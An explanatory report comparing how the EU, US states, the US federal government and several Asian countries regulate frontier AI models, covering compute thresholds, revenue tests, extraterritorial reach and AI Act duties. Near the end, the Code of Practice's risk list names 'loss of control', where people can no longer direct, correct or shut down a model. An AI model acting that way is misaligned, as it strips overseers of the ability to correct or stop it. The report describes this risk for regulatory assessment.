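# Frontier AI Model Regulation in the United States and Asia Compared with the European Union

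## The laws, the regulators and the terms they use

Frontier AI regulation consists of the laws and official guidance that apply to the most capable artificial intelligence models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The European Union (EU) adopted a comprehensive statute, the AI Act, in 2024. The United States has no federal statute on these models. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws, and the federal government relies mainly on an executive order that sets up a voluntary review. In Asia, China requires companies to register generative AI services before offering them to the public, while Singapore publishes voluntary guidelines. A developer, the company that trains a model, often releases the same model in many of these places at once and has to work out which rules apply.

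*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes up to June 2026. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess their models for dangerous capabilities and take steps to reduce the risks. It also found wide disagreement about which models, companies and kinds of harm should be covered, and much of that disagreement comes from how the rules define their terms.

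### Models, weights and compute

A foundation model is a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Nearly all of today's foundation models are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes such a network as layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength, or weight. During training, an algorithm runs vast numbers of examples through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The main phase, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model in post-training, for instance by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. The finished weights are for practical purposes the model, because anyone who has them and enough hardware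 can run it.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The similar abbreviation FLOPS can mean operations per second, a measure of speed. CSIS describes the legal thresholds that way, but they refer to total operations. The EU's threshold for its upper tier is 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros), and the threshold in the US state laws is ten times higher. Few companies reach these thresholds because building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

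An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to the model. People often call downloadable models "open source", which is usually wrong. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that most such releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline. The distinction matters legally in Europe, where open models qualify for some exemptions only if their licence is genuinely free and they fall below the upper tier. Tse and colleagues also stress that a developer cannot reverse the release of a model's weights, but can still release the weights of a closed model later.

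### Model, system and service

A law can impose duties at the level of the model, the system or the service. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and web access. Under *Recital 97*, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. A service is the offer of a working system to users, regardless of who built its parts.

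Suppose one company trains a model, a second builds a customer-service chatbot on it, and an airline puts the chatbot on its website. The California and New York laws impose duties only on the company that trained the model. The EU's AI Act has rules for all three. It calls the first company the provider of a model, the second the provider of a system, and the airline a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses a system under its own authority. Chinese regulators start with the service that is available to the public.

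The choice matters most for a model that its developer never releases. In California, a large developer must still send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. China's rules on public generative AI services do not cover unreleased models. In the EU, model duties begin when the provider places the model on the market, and under Recital 97 they do not apply to purely internal uses that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, so it is open to argument whether those duties cover the most capable models that a company does not release.

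### The European design

The AI Act is a single regulation that applies across all EU member states. Its original core covers AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk, based on how a system is used: a few banned practices, high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, limited risk, and minimal or no risk. This scheme does not suit a model with thousands of possible uses. CSIS recounts that EU lawmakers scrambled to modify the bill after ChatGPT arrived. The final Act has a separate chapter for models.

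The chapter covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. *Article 3* on the European Commission's site defines a GPAI model as one that shows significant generality, is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can form part of many downstream systems. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. All providers have some documentation and copyright duties, with the relief for open models already mentioned.

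The next tier up is GPAI models with systemic risk, whose providers must also evaluate the models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. A model belongs in this tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the group changes as the technology advances. Compute above the threshold only creates a presumption that a model belongs in the tier. The provider can argue that it does not, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. In the Act, "systemic risk" means large-scale harm that stems from high-impact capabilities and can spread through the products built on the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the same phrase for effects of widespread AI use on society, such as disruption of the labour market.

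The Commission has exclusive power to enforce the AI Act's chapter on GPAI models and works through its AI Office, while national authorities supervise most systems. Marcelin (2026) calls this division a hybrid model in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. The July 2026 amendments, published as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union, also give the AI Office sole charge of systems built on a GPAI model when companies in the same group develop both, with exceptions for areas such as those with their own sectoral supervisors. A developer that sells a chatbot built on its own model will therefore deal mostly with the AI Office, while a start-up that builds on another company's model will usually deal with a national authority.

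Providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the code's safety chapter. Meta declined to sign and has to show that it complies by other means.

### The regimes compared

| Jurisdiction | Main instrument | What it regulates | Does it bind? | Who enforces it | Status in December 2026 |
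|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act (2024, amended July 2026) | GPAI models, with an upper tier for systemic risk; AI systems by use | Yes | AI Office for models; mostly national authorities for systems | Model duties in force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026; high-risk system rules start in December 2027 |
| US federal government | Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Covered frontier models | No, participation is voluntary | Nobody; federal testers work by agreement with developers | In effect; no federal statute on frontier models |
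| California | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | Developers of frontier models, chiefly large ones | Yes | Attorney General; Office of Emergency Services receives reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | RAISE Act | As in California | Yes | Attorney General; Department of Financial Services receives reports | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) | As in California | Yes | Attorney General and the state emergency management agency | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 |
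| South Korea | AI Basic Act | Generative AI, high-impact uses, and very large "high-performance" systems | Yes | Ministry of Science and ICT | In force since January 2026; fines mostly on hold |
| China | Interim Measures for generative AI services (2023) | Generative AI services for the public in mainland China | Yes | Cyberspace Administration of China, with other ministries | In force since August 2023 |
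| Japan | AI Promotion Act (2025) | AI research, development and use in general | A statute without penalties | No enforcer; a Cabinet headquarters coordinates policy | Fully in force since September 2025 |
| Singapore | Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI (2024) | Development and use of generative AI | No | Nobody; the media and technology regulator promotes it | Current guidance |
| India | AI Governance Guidelines (2025) | AI in general | No, though existing laws apply | Nobody; the electronics and IT ministry leads | Current guidance |
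| Taiwan | AI Basic Act | Principles for government AI policy | Mainly on public bodies | National Science and Technology Council leads | In force since January 2026 |
| Vietnam | Law on Artificial Intelligence (2025) | AI systems by level of risk | Yes | Ministry of Science and Technology | In force since March 2026, with transition periods |

The column on binding force doesn't fully show how governments act in practice. South Korea's statute is fully binding, but the ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. The US executive order is voluntary and doesn't require any developer to hand over a model, but the federal government has also used compulsory powers. In the same month as the order, it used an export-control directive to cut off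 non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, according to CSIS, though the measure proved temporary.

### Four ways to pick a target

Legislators who want special rules for the most capable models need a way to identify them, and no test measures danger directly. Some regimes in the table rely on training compute, tested capability or public availability, while others create no special category.

California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than a set number of computing operations, and most of the duties fall only on developers whose revenue also exceeds a threshold. The compute threshold is practical because a developer can estimate the figure before training begins, and no official has to test anything. But compute is becoming less closely tied to capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from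 letting models work longer on each answer. It also describes distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek reportedly spent about $10,000 on fine-tuning its V3 model this way, on top of an undisclosed pre-training cost. A cheap model can thus gain abilities that once required a very large training run. The EU can partly address this problem by designating models below its compute threshold, but California has no equivalent power.

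Executive Order 14409 identifies covered frontier models through a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The background was Anthropic's Mythos model, which by April 2026 could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. A capability test directly targets the government's concern, and it would catch a dangerous model that was cheap to train. But a developer cannot determine from its own training records whether its model is covered. Testing is also uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between how systems perform in tests before release and in real work.

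China's Interim Measures apply to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China, whatever the size of the underlying model. They cover a modest chatbot with an open sign-up page, but not a far stronger model that a company uses only for its own research. This scope suits a regulator concerned mainly with what the public reads and sees, but it is poorly suited to risks such as the theft of a model's weights, which can arise before launch.

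Japan's AI Promotion Act covers AI in general and has no special category for frontier models. It therefore has no threshold that could go out of date, but it gives frontier developers only the same broad duty to cooperate with government policy as any other AI business.

Several regimes combine these tests. South Korea's safety duties, for example, depend on training compute, the use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. CSIS concludes that EU law covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any current US state law.

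### Reach beyond the border

Most of these laws apply to an activity inside the jurisdiction, usually supplying a product to people there, regardless of where the developer has its offices. Product law has long worked this way. A foreign carmaker that sells in Germany, for example, has to meet the safety rules that apply there.

The AI Act applies to providers that place GPAI models on the EU market, whether they are established in the Union or in a third country (Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the statute). Placing a model on the market means first making it available there in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not users pay. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, downloads, APIs, cloud services and integration into applications all count as making a model available. A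 company in San Francisco or Hangzhou that offers its weights to Europeans as a free download can therefore be a provider under the Act.

For AI systems, the Act also covers providers and deployers in third countries when the output of their system is used in the Union. An American firm that runs its screening software in Ohio and sends a ranked list of applicants to an employer in Lyon is therefore within scope. The Act has no such rule for models, which leaves a gap when a developer sells a model only outside Europe and a customer then builds it into a product for the EU market. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a widely used guide to the Act, argues from Recital 97 that the Act could still cover the model's developer in this case, but concedes that this reading has not yet been confirmed in practice.

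The American state laws can also apply to developers based elsewhere, and they do this with less text. California defines a frontier developer by what the company has trained, regardless of where it is headquartered. From January 2027, Illinois will require large developers to have a current disclosure statement on file to operate a frontier model in the state, with a penalty of $1,000 for each day they operate without one.

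Rules are harder to enforce against a company with no local presence, so the EU and South Korea make some foreign companies appoint a local representative whom officials can contact. China's regulators can have a non-compliant foreign service blocked. The EU's AI Office can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can request that it withdraw a model from the EU market. A provider that serves its model through an API can comply within hours. If the weights are already on thousands of private machines, withdrawal ends the provider's own distribution but does little about those copies.

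## Working out which laws cover a model

The European Union, three American states and South Korea all use training compute to identify the most capable models, and the American states also consider the developer's annual revenue. A developer that knows these two figures can work out most of its legal position before release. It cannot use them to tell whether China's service-based rules apply or whether a model meets the classified test in the US federal review.

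### Estimating training compute

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the training data, the model makes a forward pass, in which it predicts the next token, and a backward pass, in which the training algorithm works out how to adjust each weight. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter (another name for a weight), one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about four. This gives the standard estimate:

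C = 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If the developer trains the model on the same data several times, each pass counts towards D.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which contain many sub-networks and send each token through only a few of them. For these, N should be the number of parameters active per token, because the others are not used to process it. Using the wrong number can put a model in the wrong legal category. For a model with 670 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, trained on 15 trillion tokens, the total gives 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU's upper threshold, while the active figure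 gives 3.3 × 10^24, well below it.

A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware records by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the average share of that speed achieved. The Commission's example is a language model that took 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

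Running both methods is a useful check. A dense model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP by the formula. On the same chips at the same utilisation, that takes about 20 million chip-hours, or 84 days on 10,000 chips. If the logged chip-hours are far higher, the token count is probably incomplete.

The Commission accepts any method of estimating training compute that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%, as long as the provider documents its assumptions. All operations count equally whatever their numerical precision, so training with low-precision arithmetic does not reduce the total.

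### What goes into the count

Applying 6ND to pre-training alone underestimates a model's training compute. The EU counts compute differently for its two thresholds. For the lower threshold, a provider counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. For the upper threshold, it counts the cumulative total, which generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities before deployment.

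The compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text that a model has written, counts toward that total unless the data is publicly accessible. Discarded data counts too, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to count the compute for all 100. Generation needs only forward passes, so it takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. A 400-billion-parameter model that writes 5 trillion tokens uses about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 40% of the EU's upper threshold.

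In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the training algorithm reinforces the attempts that score well. The model generates each attempt and learns from the results, so by the same reasoning the compute used for failed attempts counts too. If a developer merges several models or starts from existing weights, the compute that produced those weights also counts.

The Commission lets providers leave out safety testing, other evaluations, and research whose only contribution was what the staff learned. They can also leave out the training of the parent model in distillation and of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score attempts in reinforcement learning.

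California's statute is less detailed on this point. It counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. It doesn't mention synthetic data, so a developer near the threshold has to decide whether generating the data was part of training. Counting that compute is safer. South Korea's threshold refers to cumulative compute, which also suggests including post-training.

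### The EU's two thresholds

The AI Act defines a GPAI model by its generality but sets no numerical threshold, so the Commission's guidelines add one. Under the guidelines, a model counts as GPAI if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or audio) or turn text into images or video. The draft guidelines had proposed 10^22, according to *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird. The Commission raised the figure because several of the smaller models it had used as reference points came from academic or non-profit groups and were used only for research.

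The Commission chose 10^23 as the typical training compute for a one-billion-parameter model trained on a large amount of data, but compute only loosely tracks parameter count. In the Commission's own examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the threshold at 7.5 × 10^22, while one with only 600 million parameters exceeds it at 1.3 × 10^23 because it was trained on eleven times as much data.

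The threshold is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not a GPAI model if it can only transcribe speech, while a model below the threshold is one if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The EU AI Act itself sets the upper threshold in *Article 51*, under which a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities when its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, after meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Developers reserve their chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main pre-training run. The deadline can therefore expire before training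 has properly begun. The notification must state the compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider arrived at it. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking its compute throughout the model's life.

A provider can use the notification to argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The obvious argument is that the model is not among the most advanced, which the provider must support with actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission compares the model with the leading models at the time and considers how far its compute exceeds the threshold. Safeguards do not justify an exclusion, because the Commission regards them as managing a risk that still exists.

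The provider's duties continue until the Commission says that it accepts the argument. After that, the provider must notify again if the relevant facts change substantially.

The Commission can designate a model below the 10^25 threshold on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria it lists include capability evaluations, the number of users, scalability and access to tools. In its answers on AI agents (systems that take actions through other software), the Commission adds that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive. The provider's duties begin when it learns of the decision, and it can request a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. If a provider should have notified the Commission but did not, its duties run from the day the model met the threshold, and it can be fined.

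A provider near a threshold can first ask informally whether the law covers its model. Technical dialogue with companies has been the AI Office's main tool since 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*.

These tests matter only if the company places the model on the EU market, which can happen without a European launch. The Future of Life Institute says the Act can cover a model sold only outside Europe once a customer builds it into a product for the EU, and the Commission's guidelines support this reading. The Commission treats the developer as the provider unless the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the EU, in which case the customer becomes the provider. Some internal uses also count, and Andrš (2026) warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* not to assume that unreleased models are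 out of scope.

### The American and South Korean tests

In California, New York and Illinois, a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, regardless of how well it performs. California's law applies to anyone who has trained such a model or started to, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains, so a company can become a frontier developer months before it has anything to release.

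Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a company's affiliates as persons that control it, that it controls, or that are under the same control, directly or through intermediaries. The test is not limited to revenue from AI, so a small laboratory owned by a supermarket chain could meet it because of the group's grocery sales.

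South Korea's threshold for high-performance AI is cumulative training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a guide by the law firm Cooley. The Enforcement Decree, which fills in the details of the Act, also requires that the system use state-of-the-art technology and that its risks could broadly and seriously affect people's lives, safety or fundamental rights. A model could therefore drop out of the category as technology advances, much as a model in the EU's upper tier can. Revenue is not part of this test, but it helps determine whether a foreign company needs a local representative.

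The same system can also fall under South Korea's separate rules for high-impact AI because of how people use it, as the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out. Both sets of duties then apply.

### Four models, test by test

The table shows how these tests apply to four hypothetical models, assuming that each developer offers its model in all the jurisdictions and has counted only pre-training.

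| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | European Union | California, New York, Illinois | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 9.6 × 10^22 | Just below the GPAI threshold | Not a frontier model | Below the threshold |
| 37 billion active parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10^24 | GPAI model | Not a frontier model | Below the threshold |
| 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10^25 | GPAI model, presumed to have systemic risk | Not a frontier model | Below the threshold |
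| 1 trillion active parameters, 30 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10^26 | GPAI model, presumed to have systemic risk | Frontier model; most duties apply only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Meets the compute condition; the other two must also hold |

The 8-billion-parameter model is only 4% below the GPAI threshold, and training it on another 83 billion tokens would take it over. That gap is much smaller than the 30% margin of error the Commission allows, so the developer should not rely on being below the threshold. It should ask whether the model can do a wide range of tasks competently. If so, it would be prudent to treat it as a GPAI model.

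The 37-billion-parameter model is clearly a GPAI model, but it would need three times its compute to reach the upper tier. Its developer has only the basic EU duties unless the Commission designates the model. The Commission is more likely to do so if the model performs like a much larger one.

A model with 400 billion parameters that was trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP falls under the EU's strictest rules for models, so its developer has to notify the European Commission and assess systemic risks. None of the American or Korean frontier rules, including California's, apply to it. The developer would have to use another 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice what it has already used, to reach their threshold of 10^26.

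The trillion-parameter model meets every compute test. If a start-up with $200 million in revenue and no affiliates trained it, the company would be a frontier developer under California law, but not a large frontier developer. The EU's upper tier does not distinguish between companies by revenue.

### When someone modifies another company's model

Most companies that use foundation models adapt someone else's. In the EU, a company that does this becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

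If the modifier retrains all the parameters, N is the same on both sides of the comparison, so only the number of tokens matters. For the 37-billion-parameter model, trained on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is 5 trillion more tokens, or about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Typical fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that. The Commission expects few modifications to qualify at present and describes the test as forward-looking. It chose a relative threshold because training on the same extra data takes more compute for a bigger model, so a fixed threshold would treat large and small models differently.

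If the modifier does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it does not. This can be much stricter. For the 37-billion-parameter model, it lowers the threshold by a factor of about 33, from 1.1 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22. Developers of open-weight models can prevent this by publishing their models' parameter and token counts.

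A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model was in the systemic-risk tier, the modified model is too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the risk duties. It is less clear who has modified the model when a company fine-tunes it through the original developer's API. The Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor.

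Under the indicative one-third test, a company can push a model's total training compute above 10^25 FLOP without becoming a provider. For example, if it adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 8 × 10^24, the total exceeds 10^25, but the addition is less than a third of the original compute. The Commission could still find the change significant, since the fraction is only a guide.

The original developer cannot use the one-third test for its own updates. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main pre-training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the compute used for updates is added to the model's total.

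Under California's statute, a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. A company that downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it with little compute is therefore not a frontier developer.

### How classification goes wrong

The easiest mistake is to calculate compute once, for pre-training, and never update the figure. A dense model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens uses 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP in pre-training, which is below the EU's upper threshold. Suppose the developer then runs reinforcement learning in which the model generates 2 trillion tokens of attempts and trains on all of them. Generation adds 4 × 10^23 FLOP and training adds 1.2 × 10^24, which brings the total to 1.06 × 10^25, above the threshold. The two-week notification deadline starts when the company knows that the model will pass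 the threshold, which is probably when it approves the post-training budget. If the compliance team finds out only at launch, the notification is already late.

Companies that build on third-party models tend to make a different mistake by assuming that the original developer is always responsible for the model. That is usually right for light fine-tuning, but a company that continues pre-training the 37-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens of, for example, Japanese and Korean text has passed the one-third threshold. If it places the result on the EU market, it is a provider with its own documentation and copyright duties.

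The revenue test causes trouble because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A frontier developer whose revenue passes $500 million in August 2027 has about four months to prepare before it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028. Audited accounts usually arrive after that date, so a developer that waits for them will usually start preparing too late.

An acquisition may leave a developer no time to prepare for a change in its legal status. If a group with $2 billion in revenue buys a small frontier developer in June, the group becomes an affiliate, and its revenue for the previous year is already above the threshold. The California text does not make clear whether the new status starts at once or the following January. The cautious reading is that it starts when the deal closes.

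### Where the numbers came from

The American figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

By then California's legislature had used the same figure in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that applied only to models that also cost more than $100 million to train. The bill set a separate threshold for modified models of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

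Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, tried again in 2025 with SB 53. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* links the new approach to an expert report that emphasised transparency and reporting. SB 53 kept the 10^26 figure even though Newsom had objected to using size as a test. It uses the developer's revenue instead of the cost of training, which SB 1047 had used. Latham & Watkins note that SB 53 does not make developers liable for harm that others cause with their models.

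The EU's 10^25 figure also dates from 2023, and neither it nor the GPAI threshold changed in 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), which reviews the July amendments, lists no change to either. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without new legislation, and Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

Governments have pressed the Commission to update the compute threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to lighten the burden on local companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, together with a rebuttal mechanism. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) described an internal note that made a review of the threshold one of the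 year's priorities and moved work on the other systemic-risk criteria down the list. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April the Commission had still not committed to an update, even though observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP within months.

### The argument over compute

Critics say the 10^25 threshold covers too many models, because as chips get cheaper, companies well behind the leaders can afford training runs that only the leaders could manage in 2023. They also say it misses dangerous models, because better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Raising the threshold would reduce the first problem but make the second worse.

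A compute count can miss a lot when a model is distilled from a larger one. Suppose the trillion-parameter model generates 1 trillion tokens of private training data for a student model with 37 billion active parameters, which trains on 15 trillion tokens in all. Under the Commission's rules, the student's total is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for its own training plus 2 × 10^24 for generating the data. The 1.8 × 10^26 used to train the teacher does not count. The student's total is therefore about half the upper threshold, however much of the teacher's ability it has learned.

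The training total also excludes the compute a model uses at run time, when it works longer on an answer. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, calls the Korean Act's compute thresholds blunt and argues for oversight based on performance. The Commission concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability, but defends it because it combines model size and data in one number that a provider can estimate fairly easily. The estimate is available before release, and usually before training, so it also suits duties that should start during training, such as protecting the weights from theft. Capability tests come too late for those duties because they require a model to test.

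This defence is convincing if compute is a first filter and someone can correct its mistakes. The EU can correct them through rebuttal and designation, but in the American states only the legislature can. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year (Skadden, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, 2025), but it cannot change the threshold.

Regulators may eventually have better measures than compute alone. The European Commission (2025) has published six outside studies on classifying models, which consider capabilities, changes in behaviour after modification, and reach as well as compute. For now, coverage depends heavily on where the compute threshold is set. If the EU raised its upper threshold to 10^26, the 400-billion-parameter model would leave the systemic-risk tier, and no compute-based frontier rule would apply to it in Europe,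 the American states or South Korea unless the Commission designated it.

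## Meeting the EU's duties for general-purpose models

In the EU, the developer of the 37-billion-parameter model from the previous section must meet only the basic duties for GPAI models, in Articles 53 and 54 of the AI Act. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model must also meet the systemic-risk duties in Article 55.

### Duties for every GPAI model

*Article 53*, as published on the European Commission's site, first requires the provider to keep up-to-date technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. The provider must give this documentation to the AI Office or a national authority on request. An annex to the Act lists the minimum contents, including the architecture, the number of parameters, the origin of the training data, the training compute and the energy used.

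The provider must give a separate set of documents to companies that build products on the model. The documents must enable these companies to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act, though the provider can protect its trade secrets. Signatories of the Code of Practice also agree to answer these companies' requests for more information, normally within 14 days.

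The copyright duty follows from an existing EU rule that lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, unless the owner has reserved that right. Article 53 requires model providers to have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations. The Code's copyright chapter commits signatories to using web crawlers that follow robots.txt (a file listing what automated visitors to a website may collect), do not bypass paywalls and avoid known piracy sites. The AI Office checks the policy, but the courts decide whether a particular act of copying broke the law.

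The training summary is the only document the Act requires every provider to publish. It follows a Commission template, which IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers* describes as an overview of the data with a list of the main collections. For web-scraped material, larger companies name the top 10% of domains by amount of content. A newspaper can therefore learn that its site was a major source, but not which articles the developer used. Outsiders can easily see when a summary is missing, and *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission has already pressed providers that had not published one.

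Article 54 requires a provider outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU, in writing, before the model goes on the market. The representative checks that the documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. Providers of open-weight models that qualify for the Act's exemption do not have to appoint a representative or prepare the two sets of documentation.

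### What the systemic-risk tier adds

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* sets out four duties. Providers must evaluate their models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave dangerously. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, release or use. They must also track and report serious incidents, and secure both the model and its physical infrastructure.

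Article 55 sets no level of acceptable risk and no minimum amount of testing. The Code's safety chapter fills in much of this detail. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. A signatory releasing a new model goes through roughly this sequence:

| When | What the provider does |
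|---|---|
| Within two weeks of knowing that training will pass 10^25 FLOP | Notifies the Commission |
| Within four weeks of that notification | Confirms its safety framework, and gives the AI Office the full text within five business days |
| During development | Runs lighter evaluations at points set in the framework |
| Before release | Completes the risk assessment and decides whether the risks are acceptable |
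| By the day of release | Gives the AI Office a model report; has the documentation, training summary and any representative in place |
| After release | Monitors the model, usually updates the report on its most capable models every six months, and reviews the framework every year |

### The safety chapter, step by step

The safety framework is a standing document that covers all of a provider's models in the tier. It describes the capability levels at which the provider will act, the safeguards each level requires, and when the provider expects its models to reach the next level. It also names who in the company is responsible for each risk. METR (2025) has published a template, free to reuse, that draws mainly on this chapter.

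For each model, the provider then analyses four named risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk:** the model helps someone build or use such a weapon.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model makes serious attacks on computer systems easier.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model distorts people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale.

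The provider must also look for other systemic risks, for example to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The tests should bring out the model's full abilities, because a determined attacker will use better prompts and tools than a hurried tester. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) generally calls for state-of-the-art methods and allows less advanced ones only where they can conclusively rule out the risk.

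The provider decides whether a risk is acceptable by comparing the results with its own framework. Suppose it sets three levels for cyber offence. A model at level 1 can exploit known flaws with an expert's help, one at level 2 can find new flaws in minor software by itself, and one at level 3 can break into well-defended networks by itself. The Code requires at least one level that the model has not yet reached. If the tests put the model at level 2, the provider applies the safeguards for that level, such as monitoring requests or giving access only to vetted customers. The provider also needs a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and safeguards can fail. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the provider must hold back or restrict the model until further safeguards reduce the risk.

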